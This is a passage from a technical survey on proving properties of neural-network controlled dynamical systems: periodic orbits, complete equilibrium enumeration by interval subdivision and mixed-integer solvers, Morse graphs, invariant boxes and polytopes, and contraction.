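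The procedure is as follows:

1. CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimizer, looks for starting states that maximize the total penalty over an episode of fixed length.
2. The program ranks the candidates by penalty.
3. For each candidate, Newton's method looks for a periodic orbit near part of the trajectory.
4. If it finds one, the program attempts the proof.
5. If it finds none, the program encloses the trajectory step by step in interval arithmetic, to prove that the state stays away from the target for the whole episode. The paper calls such a trajectory a persistent solution.

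### What the theorems cover

The study uses a deep network for each task and simpler controllers to replace it. These are algebraic formulas and small networks, fitted to the deep network's behaviour and then optimized for reward. For the pendulum, the study also includes the published formula. The simulators use either explicit Euler or a semi-implicit variant, which updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position. Training used the semi-implicit scheme with a step of 0.05 for the pendulum and the explicit scheme with a step of 0.01 for the cart-pole.

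| Controller | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|
| Pendulum, published formula | Orbits under the explicit scheme at step 0.05, and under both schemes at four steps from 0.01 to 0.001 |
| Pendulum, formula tuned by gradient | Orbits under the semi-implicit scheme at 0.05, and under both schemes at 0.025 and 0.0125 |
| Pendulum, formula tuned by CMA-ES | Orbits under the explicit scheme at 0.05 and 0.0125 |
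| Pendulum, 10 neurons | No theorem |
| Cart-pole, longest formula | 2,000-step persistent solutions at step 0.01, with penalties of about 26,700 (explicit) and 37,900 (semi-implicit) |
| Cart-pole, 25 neurons | 2,000-step persistent solutions at step 0.01, with penalties of about 519 (explicit) and 2.68 million (semi-implicit) |
| Cart-pole, hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons | Orbits under both schemes at steps near 0.01 and 0.005 |

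The penalties in the table come from the paper's appendix. The paper's cart-pole theorem gives values ten times as large for the formula, and the appendix does not support them. The theorem also gives 6,263 for the 25-neuron network under the explicit scheme, but the appendix lists that value at a step of 0.0025.

The result for the gradient-tuned formula is perhaps the most worrying, because its orbits exist in the simulator used for training. The pendulum keeps turning full circles and loses at least 0.18 of reward at every step. The published formula has orbits of 28 to 1,870 steps, and the longest involves about 3,740 unknowns.

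The orbits of the deep cart-pole network are much milder. In all four, the pole stays within 0.062 radians (3.5 degrees) of upright. One has 74 steps of length 0.009808, giving about 300 unknowns. All four proofs treated the step size as unknown, and the resulting steps are up to 2% shorter than the nominal ones. The theorem therefore does not prove an orbit at exactly 0.01, the step used in training. (The appendix prints the two shorter steps as 0.0004972 and 0.0004909. They must be 0.004972 and 0.004909, since each cycle then lasts about 0.7 units of time, like the other two.)

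### Why the orbit proof succeeded where simulation failed

Cyranka and colleagues could not rigorously compute the penalties of the deep network's persistent solutions. They blame the wrapping effect, which the wide layers and long episodes made worse.

A step-by-step enclosure can grow quickly even for a single neuron. Near 0.79, the map g(x) = 4x − 6 tanh(x) multiplies the distance between nearby states by 0.6, but because of the dependency problem, plain interval arithmetic multiplies the interval's width by 4 + 3.4 = 7.4 at every step. An interval of width 10⁻¹⁰ would be wider than 1 after about 12 steps. With more state variables, the wrapping effect adds to this growth. Extra digits can compensate for a while. One pendulum trajectory of 1,000 steps needed 163 bits of precision, about three times the standard 53.

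The map G avoids this accumulation. Each of its entries applies g only once, to a small box around one point of the orbit, so no enclosure passes from one step to the next. The relation between the steps is represented by A, an ordinary matrix in which positive and negative effects can cancel. Interval arithmetic still overestimates the range of each Jacobian, but shrinking the box reduces that error. This works for a periodic orbit because the orbit repeats, so finitely many equations describe it for all time.

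### Whether the orbits are stable

Cyranka and colleagues write that all the orbits whose existence they prove are necessarily stable. Their theorem establishes existence and local uniqueness, but not stability. They infer stability from their search by forward simulation, which is unlikely to stay near an unstable orbit for long because nearby trajectories move away from it.

The inference is reasonable but it has gaps. The search rewards trajectories that settle slowly, and a trajectory can settle slowly because it passes close to an unstable orbit. The pendulum run that had almost settled by time 17.8, for example, first followed an unstable orbit for a while. Newton's method, which refines the candidates, converges to unstable orbits as readily as to stable ones. For the gradient-tuned formula, the appendix lists clockwise orbits of 35, 37 and 38 steps with the same scheme and step size,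 and the proofs do not show which of them attract nearby states.

To prove that an orbit is also stable, one multiplies the Jacobians of g at its m points, in order around the orbit. If every eigenvalue of the product has absolute value below 1, the orbit is asymptotically stable. For the one-neuron orbit the product is 0.601², or about 0.36, so that orbit is stable. Alonso Mozo and colleagues make this check separately from the existence proof. It is needed because an orbit can exist without being stable, as with most of the more than 8,000 orbits they proved to exist for the logistic map, a textbook model of population growth.

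### Returns and the number of parameters

Cyranka and colleagues also ran 100 episodes of each controller in four simulators. The return is the total reward over an episode, and higher is better. Halving the step doubles the number of rewards over the same period, so the return should roughly double if the controller's behaviour is unchanged. The tables give means and standard deviations, with the training simulator in the first column.

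Pendulum (best possible return 0):

| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 | Explicit, 0.05 | Semi-implicit, 0.025 | Explicit, 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, gradient | −207 ± 183 | −604 ± 490 | −431 ± 396 | −910 ± 853 |
| Formula, CMA-ES | −165 ± 113 | −659 ± 461 | −331 ± 225 | −1,020 ± 801 |
| Published formula | −150 ± 87 | −703 ± 445 | −318 ± 190 | −994 ± 777 |
| 10 neurons | −157 ± 99 | −304 ± 308 | −311 ± 196 | −290 ± 169 |
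| Deep network | −149 ± 86 | −138 ± 77 | −298 ± 171 | −278 ± 156 |

Cart-pole (upper limit 500 at step 0.01):

| Controller | Explicit, 0.01 | Semi-implicit, 0.01 | Explicit, 0.005 | Semi-implicit, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest formula | 334 ± 37 | 220 ± 97 | 632 ± 119 | 475 ± 194 |
| 25 neurons | 333 ± 79 | 273 ± 129 | 684 ± 103 | 585 ± 229 |
| Deep network | 383 ± 9 | 381 ± 9 | 764 ± 18 | 761 ± 18 |

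The published pendulum formula scores as well as the deep network in the training simulator, and the two perform differently only when the scheme changes. For the same starting states, the formula's return differs between the two schemes by 577 on average, and the deep network's by 18.

From these results, the paper concludes in its introduction that robustness is inversely proportional to the number of parameters, but in its discussion of the pendulum that robustness increases with that number. The mean returns support the second conclusion, since the deep networks lose the least return when the simulator changes, the formulas lose the most, and the small networks usually fall in between.

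The worst cases follow controller size less consistently than the averages do. Under the semi-implicit scheme at step 0.01, the search found a trajectory of the 25-neuron network with a total penalty of 2.7 million, against about 41,000 for the longest formula. At step 0.005, it found a penalty of about 396,000 for the deep network and 11,000 for the formula. The controllers also differ in more than parameter count, since the formulas and small networks are approximations of the deep ones and went through a different final stage of tuning. The data show that these particular substitutes were more fragile on average, but not that smaller controllers are more fragile in general.

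### Later proofs

The largest later result, in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026), is for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained language model with about half a billion parameters. The model turns a text into probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word, and represents each token as a vector of 896 numbers. Jones fed the probability-weighted average of these vectors back into the model after a fixed prompt, which gives a smooth map from 896 numbers to 896 numbers. Jones used interval arithmetic to prove that this map has an attracting orbit of period 8. At another setting, attracting orbits of periods 2 and 3 coexist. Solving for the eight states together involves 7,168 unknowns, far more than in either earlier study, and here the proof also covers stability. However, the loop contains no plant, and it differs from ordinary text generation, in which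 the context grows with each token.

For neural differential equations, in which a trained network supplies the rate of change x', no comparable interval proof seems to have appeared, but there are theoretical results. *Activation Saturation and Floquet Spectrum Collapse in Neural ODEs* (2026) proves that if a system has a suitably stable periodic orbit, any network close enough to the system in both values and first derivatives has a periodic orbit nearby. To apply this to a trained network, someone would have to compute how close the network must be and then bound its error over a whole region. *Long-Time Trajectory Approximation via SA-NODEs* (2026) derives long-term error bounds for learned periodic motion, but they assume a stability property that the user must certify on the trained model or build in through the training loss.

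Other recent work guards against bugs in programs that carry out Newton-type tests by using proof assistants such as Lean, which check every logical step mechanically. Wang, Mischaikow and Gameiro (2026), in *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method*, turn the numerical bounds of a radii polynomial proof into theorems that Lean has checked. *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision* (2026) combines interval bounds with Lean to certify a water wave that a neural network had found. The theorem is about the wave, and the network only produced the guess.

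## Finding every equilibrium in a region

A search can miss equilibria, so a complete list requires certifying those found and proving that the rest of the region contains none. Enclosures of f can supply the second proof.

### Exclude, accept or split

The standard algorithm keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the whole region. It takes a box from the list and does the following:

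1. Enclose f on the box. If the enclosure of any component of f omits zero, the box contains no equilibrium, so discard it.
2. Otherwise run a Newton-type test. If the test proves that the box holds exactly one equilibrium, store the box. If it proves that the box holds none, discard it.
3. If the test is inconclusive, cut the box in two and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, every equilibrium in the region lies in a stored box.

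For the one-neuron loop x' = f(x) = x − 2 tanh(x), thirteen boxes cover [−3, 3]. Since f(−x) = −f(x), each result for a box to the right of 0 also holds for its mirror image.

| Box | Plain interval enclosure of f | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.425, 1.425] | one, by interval Newton |
| [0.5, 0.85] and mirror image | [−0.883, −0.074] | none |
| [0.85, 1.2] and mirror image | [−0.818, −0.182] | none |
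| [1.2, 1.5] and mirror image | [−0.611, −0.167] | none |
| [1.5, 1.8] and mirror image | [−0.394, −0.010] | none |
| [1.8, 2.0] and mirror image | [−0.128, 0.106] | one, by interval Newton |
| [2, 3] and mirror image | [0.009, 1.072] | none |

So the loop has exactly three equilibria in [−3, 3]. The other ten of the thirteen boxes contain none, although the proof holds only by a small margin for the two on either side of [1.8, 2.0].

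The Newton-type test can also exclude boxes that plain interval evaluation cannot. On [1.92, 2.0], the plain enclosure of f contains zero, but interval Newton returns about [1.915, 1.916], which does not overlap the box.

A search covers only a bounded region, so ruling out equilibria everywhere else takes a separate argument. For the one-neuron loop, that argument uses the limit on the controller's output. In *Complete mathematical characterization of two simple toggle-switch biological systems*, Richard, Richard and colleagues used a similar limit for a pair of genes that regulate each other. Neither concentration can exceed a known constant at equilibrium, so those constants bound the region to search.

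The search is also smaller for mechanical plants. Their states consist of positions and velocities, and every velocity is zero at an equilibrium, so the search only has to cover positions. For a pendulum, this means searching over only the angle.

### Cuts and contractors

The thirteen boxes above were well chosen by hand. A program that starts by halving [−3, 3] cuts exactly at the equilibrium 0. No Newton-type test can then confirm the equilibrium there, however many times the program splits the halves, because 0 always lies on the edge of a box.

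*Central configurations in planar n-body problem for n = 5, 6, 7* (Moczurad and Zgliczyński, 2019) avoids this by extending each half slightly past the cut. The halves then overlap, so the program may find the same equilibrium twice. To detect duplicates, it runs the search again on the smallest box that contains both results. If that box holds exactly one solution, the two results are the same.

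Splitting takes a lot of computation, so solvers first try to shrink each box. An equilibrium of the one-neuron loop satisfies x = 2 tanh(x). If x lies in [0.5, 3], then 2 tanh(x) lies in about [0.924, 1.990], and x must lie there too. Repeating the step gives [1.456, 1.927], then [1.794, 1.917], then [1.892, 1.915]. The last interval lies inside [1.8, 2.0], which the Newton-type test has already settled, so these four quick steps replace five exclusion boxes.

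A contractor is a rule that shrinks a box without losing solutions. This one cannot shrink [−0.5, 0.5], because 2 tanh(x) has a wider range there than x. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* reports in its survey that contractors also shrink boxes less when a variable occurs several times in an equation. Solvers usually apply the fast contractors first, then Newton-type tests, and split the box only when neither makes much progress.

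### How small the boxes have to be

Moczurad and Zgliczyński's study gives a good idea of the box sizes in a harder problem, finding all central configurations. A central configuration is an arrangement of gravitating bodies that can rotate about their common centre of mass without changing shape, so it is an equilibrium in a frame that rotates with the bodies. For equal masses in a plane, Moczurad and Zgliczyński proved that there are exactly 5 central configurations of five bodies, 9 of six and 14 of seven, counting arrangements that differ only in position, size, orientation, reflection or labelling as one.

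The Krawczyk test was of use only on boxes narrower than about 0.01 in every direction. On wider boxes, the result usually covered the whole box. They measured the effect of the size at which the program starts to run the test, for five bodies:

| Largest box given to the Krawczyk test | Run time | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 209 seconds | 585,151 |
| 0.01 | 119 seconds | 12,886 |
| 0.001 | 189 seconds | 0 |
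| 0.0001 | 268 seconds | 0 |

The program wastes time on tests that fail if the limit is 0.1, and on splitting boxes that the test could already have settled if the limit is 0.0001.

Moczurad and Zgliczyński were surprised that excluding boxes was the most demanding part, while proving existence close to a solution was relatively easy. The complete search took 25 seconds for five bodies, an hour for six and 99 hours for seven on a large parallel machine. They could not complete it for eight, though they could still prove that individual configurations exist for eight, nine and ten bodies.

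The figure of 0.01 varies between problems because it depends on how fast the Jacobian changes, and gravity changes very fast when two bodies are close. For the one-neuron loop, the test succeeds on a box of width 1. With the controller −2 tanh(100x), the radii polynomial test works only up to a radius of 0.0129 around the equilibrium at 0, so a steep controller can require boxes about as small as those of the n-body problem.

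### Boxes pile up near a degenerate equilibrium

At gain 1, the loop becomes x' = x − tanh(x), and its only equilibrium, 0, is degenerate. No Newton-type test can accept a box that contains 0, so the program keeps splitting it.

The neighbouring boxes are also hard to exclude, because f is only about x³/3 near 0. To exclude a box [a, b] to the right of 0, plain interval arithmetic needs a > tanh(b), which limits the width of the box to about a³/3. At a = 0.1 the limit is 0.0003, and at a = 0.01 it is 3 × 10⁻⁷. Excluding everything from 0.01 to 1 takes about 15,000 boxes, and starting from 0.005 takes about 60,000.

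Bounds that use the slope do much better here. The slope, tanh²(x), also shrinks towards 0 as x approaches 0, and the centred form rules out equilibria from 0.01 to 1 with eleven boxes. With several variables the gain is usually smaller, because the slopes in other directions may not shrink. Neither kind of bound can settle the box that contains 0.

Programs therefore stop splitting boxes at some minimum width, the tolerance. If a program reports the leftover boxes as undecided, every equilibrium lies in either an accepted box or an undecided one, and the user can see where the proof is incomplete. Very small boxes may not isolate a solution, so counting them as equilibria would be a mistake, but *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* notes that most algorithms in the literature include them in the output.

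A search that drops undecided boxes can miss equilibria. The algorithm that Richard and colleagues describe skips any box smaller than the tolerance without recording it. Their conclusion still holds, because a geometric argument shows that the gene circuit has at most three equilibria, and they only claim a result when the program finds all three. For a controller without such an upper limit, the algorithm would need to record the undecided boxes.

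Bugs or unsafe shortcuts can also make a solver's search incomplete. Subdivision solvers have a reputation for reliability, but the dataset paper's experiments with two established ones, IbexSolve and RealPaver, on hundreds of systems suggest that IbexSolve occasionally misses solutions.

### One linear system per activation pattern

A ReLU network allows a different search that does not depend on box sizes. An activation pattern lists which hidden neurons are on (z ≥ 0) and which are off (z ≤ 0). The states that produce a given pattern form a region bounded by flat faces, on which the controller is a linear function plus a constant, u = Kx + k. If the plant is also linear, x' = Ax + Bu, then an equilibrium in that region satisfies

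(A + BK)x + Bk = 0.

This is a linear system. If the matrix A + BK is invertible, the system has one solution, which is an equilibrium if it lies in the region. If the solution lies outside the region, it is what *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) calls a virtual fixed point, a point where the formula for one region equals zero but a different formula applies. According to that paper, most of the solutions are virtual in practice.

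For example, the saturated loop x' = x − k sat(x) uses two ReLUs, with inputs x + 1 and x − 1. Of the four patterns, one is impossible, because x − 1 cannot be positive while x + 1 is negative. The other three give the following solutions:

| Region | Equation | Gain k = 2 | Gain k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | x + k = 0 | −2, real | −0.5, virtual |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | (1 − k)x = 0 | 0, real | 0, real |
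| x ≥ 1 | x − k = 0 | 2, real | 0.5, virtual |

The loop has exactly three equilibria at gain 2 and exactly one at gain 0.5. No interval test was necessary, and the kinks at ±1 caused no difficulty.

A complete search has to include region boundaries, remove duplicates and handle each singular system separately. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) computes all the regions of a ReLU network and solves the fixed-point equation in each one. It keeps a solution only if it is unique and lies in the interior of its region. At gain 1, every point of [−1, 1] is an equilibrium of the saturated loop. The equation for the middle region has infinitely many solutions, and the equations for the two outer regions have their solutions at −1 and 1, on the boundaries. Under RPM's rule, the search would therefore find no equilibria.

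A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N on/off patterns in principle, but far fewer occur. With one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off at a flat surface in the state space. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) uses a classical formula for how many regions N such surfaces can create, and applies it to recurrent networks whose activity stays in a few dimensions. In two dimensions the maximum is 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2, so a controller with 100 neurons and two state variables has at most 5,051 regions, compared with about 10³⁰ patterns. Additional layers divide these regions further.

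If there are too many regions to check even among those that occur, the SCYFI heuristic uses each virtual fixed point to choose the next pattern to try. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that this greatly reduces the computation and finds both stable and unstable fixed points. But because SCYFI does not examine every region, it does not prove that it has found every equilibrium.

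Such a proof would also help check assumptions used in stability analysis. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) aims to prove stability for a piecewise-linear loop, assuming that its only equilibrium is at the origin. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) assumes that the controller's output is zero at the origin, which makes the origin an equilibrium but does not exclude others. Enumeration can check the first paper's stronger assumption if the loop is small enough.

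### Leaving the patterns to a solver

A mixed-integer solver can search the patterns without listing them all. It handles linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input z between l < 0 and u > 0 and output y, add a variable p that is either 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ up, y ≤ z − l(1 − p).

If p = 1, these constraints force y = z, and if p = 0, they force y = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. Bound propagation supplies the bounds l and u, and tighter bounds speed up the search. Adding the plant's equation, Ax + Bu = 0, where u is the control input, turns the search for an equilibrium into a feasibility problem.

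To find all the equilibria, the program solves this problem repeatedly. After each solution, it adds an inequality requiring at least one p to differ from the pattern just found. For the saturated loop at gain 2, the solver returns −2, 0 and 2 in some order. On the fourth attempt, the problem is infeasible, so the list is complete. The solver doesn't have to try every pattern, since one linear bound can often rule out thousands of them. If a pattern's linear system is singular, the program must look for further solutions in that region before excluding the pattern.

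*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) uses the same encoding to check stability. It computes the largest difference between a network and a slower controller already known to be stable. If the difference is small enough, the closed loop with the network is stable too.

A satisfiability solver can do the same search using logic instead of the variables p. For each neuron, it chooses either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. It checks whether the resulting linear constraints are consistent and uses each contradiction to rule out combinations of choices. Some of these solvers use exact fractions, whereas mixed-integer solvers normally use floating-point numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. An "infeasible" result from a floating-point solver is therefore strong evidence rather than a proof, unless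 a separate program checks it.

### Nonlinear plants and solver tolerance

Most plants are nonlinear, so the equilibrium equation in each region is nonlinear even though the controller is affine there, and one region can contain several equilibria. Take a pendulum with angle θ from upright and θ'' = sin(θ) + u, controlled by u = −0.5 sat(θ). For θ > 1, the controller's output is constant and an equilibrium needs sin(θ) = 0.5. If the controller does not reset the angle after a full turn, that single region contains many equilibria, including those at about 2.618, 6.807 and 8.901. A search that excludes a pattern after finding its first solution would miss the rest.

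One remedy is to run the subdivision algorithm inside each region, where the closed loop is smooth. Another is to keep the mixed-integer encoding and replace the sine with linear upper and lower bounds. If this relaxed problem is infeasible, so is the original, but if it has a solution, the original may still have none. The program then has to split the range of θ and use tighter bounds.

The solver dReal accepts functions such as sine and tanh directly. It combines logical case-splitting with interval contractors and returns either "unsat" or "delta-sat". "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution. "Delta-sat" means that the formula has a solution if every equation and inequality may be violated by up to a tolerance δ.

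If dReal returns "unsat" for f(x) = 0 on a region, f has no zero there, whatever the tolerance. A "delta-sat" result does not prove that a zero exists. For example, the loop x' = x² + 10⁻¹² has no equilibrium, but with a tolerance of 0.001 dReal may return "delta-sat", because x² + 10⁻¹² is below 0.001 near x = 0.

To prove that a list of equilibria is complete, one uses dReal to search for an equilibrium outside the boxes that the Newton-type tests have accepted. In the one-neuron loop, |f| is at least 0.07 everywhere in [−3, 3] outside [−0.5, 0.5] and ±[1.8, 2.0], so a tolerance of 0.001 is small enough to guarantee the answer "unsat". If the accepted boxes extended only 10⁻⁶ from each equilibrium, |f| would be smaller than 10⁻⁶ just outside some of them, and dReal could not rule out another equilibrium there with the same tolerance. The largest box on which uniqueness can be proved is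 therefore more useful than the smallest.

### Morse graphs

All of these are searches for equilibria and miss periodic orbits. Set-oriented methods enclose both. They divide the region into cells and draw an arrow from each cell to every cell that its image under the closed-loop map touches. A cell that contains an equilibrium has an arrow to itself, which counts as a cycle, and the cells along a periodic orbit also form a cycle of arrows. Any cell not on a cycle therefore contains no equilibrium and no point of a periodic orbit.

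Cells that can all reach one another form a recurrent set. The Morse graph has one node for each recurrent set and arrows showing which sets can lead to which.

For the one-neuron loop under Euler's method with step 1, g(x) = 2x − 2 tanh(x). Dividing [−3, 3] into twelve cells of width 0.5 gives a Morse graph with seven nodes: [−0.5, 0.5], ±[1, 1.5], ±[1.5, 2] and ±[2, 2.5]. Only three contain equilibria. The cell [1, 1.5], for example, has the image [0.477, 1.190], which overlaps the cell even though every state in the cell moves towards 0. With smaller cells, these false alarms cover less of the region but do not disappear, because the cells next to the one that contains 1.915 still overlap their own images.

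A node thus shows where recurrent behaviour could be but does not prove that any exists. Proving existence requires a Newton-type test or the Conley index, a topological invariant related to the degree. A nontrivial index proves that some state stays in the region forever. A trivial index is inconclusive, as *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025) notes, just as a degree of zero does not rule out an equilibrium.

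In *Morse Graphs*, Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022) applied the method to controllers for three systems with two to four state variables: a pendulum, a car that cannot reverse and a two-link robot. They simulated the loop for a short time from the corners of each cell and drew a ball around each end point. The balls cover the cell's whole image if their radius is at least half the cell's diameter times the Lipschitz constant of the simulated map.

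For a pendulum controller trained by reinforcement learning, the method identified 98.5% of the region of attraction, as measured by fine-grained simulation. A competing method that trains a neural network to estimate the region found 30%. For a learned car controller, a coarse grid produced a ring-shaped recurrent set, because the car drives a loop when it reaches the goal at the wrong angle. A finer grid showed that the loop does not repeat and left a smaller recurrent set around the goal. For a linear car controller, the grid was too coarse to be useful, since a single recurrent set filled 74% of the state space.

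These results are not proofs, because Vieira and colleagues had only an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. If the estimate is too low, arrows may be missing and an equilibrium could lie in a cell that the graph marks as clear. Interval enclosures of each cell's image would avoid this problem when the equations and the network's weights are available. In pure mathematics, *On Parameter Loci of the Hénon Family* (Arai and Ishii, 2018) combines set-oriented computation, interval arithmetic and the Krawczyk test to prove a theorem about a two-dimensional chaotic map.

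A grid over dozens of state variables is too large to compute, so Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (*MORALS*, 2023) trained a network to compress the state to two numbers and computed the Morse graph there. For a simulated humanoid with 67 state variables, 91% of the starting states that the method placed in the desired region of attraction succeeded. This is only slightly better than the 89% it got when they compressed to three numbers, where it labelled every starting state a success.

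Compression can also change the Morse graph. Attractors lie in the nodes with no outgoing arrows, and in one example from *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026), the original system's graph has two such nodes while a compressed model's graph has three. Merging nodes restored the agreement, but that example had the original graph for comparison. No such graph is available for the 67-variable humanoid, so an equilibrium hidden by the compression would go unnoticed.

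## Regions that trajectories cannot leave, and contraction

A complete list of equilibria does not show which one, if any, a given trajectory approaches. Proving that trajectories cannot leave some region narrows the possibilities, and proving that they also draw closer together can determine the answer.

### Reachable sets over a finite horizon

For a given set of starting states, the reachable set at time t contains every state the loop can be in at that time. Reachability analysis encloses these sets from time 0 up to a chosen time, the horizon. If none of the enclosures contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe until the horizon.

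A proof over a finite time horizon does not cover later times. In the one-neuron loop x' = x − 2 tanh(x), states that start in [1.80, 1.92] lie in about [1.66, 1.93] one unit of time later, so x stays below 2 for that long. But the trajectory from 1.92 later grows without limit. A longer horizon would reveal this growth, but trajectories that start above the equilibrium at 1.915 take longer to escape the closer they start to it. The wrapping effect also tends to loosen the enclosures over time.

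Bounds computed over a finite time hold for all time if the computed set of states at the end of that time lies inside the starting set. For example, a state that starts in [−1.9, 1.9] is within ±1.881 after one unit of time. This range is inside the starting set, so the same bounds hold for every later unit of time.

### Invariant boxes

A set is forward-invariant if no trajectory that starts inside it ever leaves. For a box, one can prove this without following any trajectory, by checking the direction of f on the faces. If coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the box is forward-invariant when, for every i,

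- fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 wherever xᵢ = lᵢ
- fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 wherever xᵢ = uᵢ

This is a special case of Nagumo's theorem. Only the component of f perpendicular to a face matters, because the other components move the state along the face. With one state variable, each face is a single point. The one-neuron loop has f(1.9) = −0.0125 and f(−1.9) = 0.0125, so [−1.9, 1.9] is invariant. Miranda's test uses the same sign conditions, so a box that meets them also contains at least one equilibrium.

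With n state variables, a program has to bound one component of f on each of the box's 2n faces. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, do this with linear bounds on the network, which preserve much of the relation between the state and the control input. They also prove that if the bounds on the faces are exact, a box that fails the test is not invariant. For a linear plant with a ReLU controller, a mixed-integer solver can compute the exact bounds.

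Some stable loops have no invariant box. Consider

x₁' = −x₁ + a x₂, x₂' = −a x₁ − x₂.

Every trajectory spirals into the origin, turning faster when a is larger. On the face x₁ = 1 of the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], x₁' is at most −1 + a, with equality at the corner x₂ = 1. The other faces give the same bound, so the square is invariant if a ≤ 1. For a > 1, no box is invariant, although the origin still attracts every state.

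### The embedding system

The bounds on the faces can also give a box that moves with the trajectories. Each lower end lᵢ moves at a velocity equal to the lower bound on fᵢ over its face, and each upper end uᵢ moves at the upper bound over its face. These 2n equations are called the embedding system. No trajectory can overtake a moving face, so the box always contains the reachable set. Jafarpour and colleagues used this for finite-horizon analysis, where one simulation of the embedding system encloses the trajectories from a box of starting states. Splitting the starting box and simulating each part gives tighter enclosures.

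Harapanahalli and colleagues proved that if no face of the box moves outwards at the start, none ever will, because a smaller box gives bounds on f that are at least as tight. The boxes along the trajectory are therefore nested, and each is forward-invariant. Their lower ends never fall and their upper ends never rise, so they converge to the ends of a limiting box, which attracts every trajectory that starts in the first box.

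For example, add an unknown disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1 to the one-neuron loop. The embedding system is

l' = l − 2 tanh(l) − 0.1, u' = u − 2 tanh(u) + 0.1.

The equation for u is the loop's equation with a bias of 0.1, and its equilibria are about −2.03, 0.1007 and 1.79. From u = 1.78, the upper end falls to 0.1007, and the lower end correspondingly rises to −0.1007. Every trajectory that starts in [−1.78, 1.78] therefore stays there and approaches [−0.1007, 0.1007], however w varies over time. The method does not determine where in that smaller interval the state ends up, and the state may never settle if w keeps changing.

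### Slanted sets

If the state includes a position and its velocity, no box is invariant under any controller. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) explain this with the plant x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u. On the face where the position x₁ is largest, the velocity x₂ can be positive, and then the position leaves the box. The control input can't prevent this because it acts only on the velocity.

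A change of coordinates solves the problem. With u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the combinations y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂ satisfy y₁' = −y₁ and y₂' = −2y₂. Any box around the origin in these coordinates is invariant, and it corresponds to a parallelogram in the original coordinates, or a parallelotope in higher dimensions. The eigenvectors of the Jacobian at an equilibrium suggest which combinations to use.

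Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan tested parallelotopes on two vehicles moving in a plane, a leader and a follower, with eight state variables in total. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader. It was trained on 5.7 million examples from a slower optimal controller that drives the leader to the origin while avoiding four obstacles. The follower uses a simple classical controller. A disturbance of up to 0.005 acts on each component of acceleration.

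They simulated the undisturbed loop until both vehicles came to rest, about 0.01 from the target, and took the coordinates from the loop linearized at that point. Verifying a first parallelotope took 0.38 seconds. They then ran the embedding system forwards until it had nearly converged, and backwards until the conditions on the faces failed. This gave 93 nested invariant sets in 40.28 seconds. The first set extends at most 0.06 from the resting point in each component of the leader's position, and the nearest obstacle is about 3.4 away, so the proof covers behaviour close to the target but not the route around the obstacles.

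Harapanahalli and Coogan allow polytopes, which can have more sides than a parallelotope. In the position and velocity example, one such polytope is the set where |x₁|, |x₂| and |x₁ + x₂| are all at most 1. On the side x₁ = 1, the third inequality forces x₂ ≤ 0, so the position cannot increase. The extra sides also help with rotation. When a > 1, the spiral has no invariant parallelogram, but a regular octagon is invariant up to a ≈ 2.41.

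Harapanahalli and Coogan train the controller with a penalty for violating the conditions, so that it makes a chosen polytope invariant. They tested this on a segway model with three state variables and 11 parameters, each of which may be off by 2%. Set-up took 139 seconds and training took 11 seconds. An earlier method, which samples the boundary of the set, took 2,758 seconds, but the new region had only about a hundredth of the volume of the earlier one (0.00152 against 0.158). For a line of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables, set-up and training took about 25 minutes.

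An invariant region can still contain unwanted equilibria. The plant x' = −x + u with the controller u = 2 tanh(x) has the same three equilibria as the one-neuron loop, but here the outer two are stable and 0 is unstable. The interval [−3, 3] is invariant and contains all three.

Enforcing invariance with a safety filter, which changes the control input as little as possible to keep the state inside a safe set, can create unwanted equilibria. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, note that some of these can be stable, even if the loop had only the intended equilibrium before the filter was added. They propose computing reachable sets while the system runs to detect when it is heading for an unwanted equilibrium. To make this fast enough, they replace the filter with a neural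 network and enlarge the computed sets to allow for the network's error, which they assume has a known bound.

### Contraction

A loop is contracting if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks at a guaranteed rate c > 0, so that

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ e^(−ct) |x(0) − y(0)|.

With one state variable, the loop is contracting at rate c on an invariant interval if the slope of f is at most −c there. With several, the matrix measure μ of the Jacobian Df(x) replaces the slope, and the loop is contracting at rate c on a convex invariant set if μ(Df(x)) ≤ −c throughout the set. For Euclidean distance, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2.

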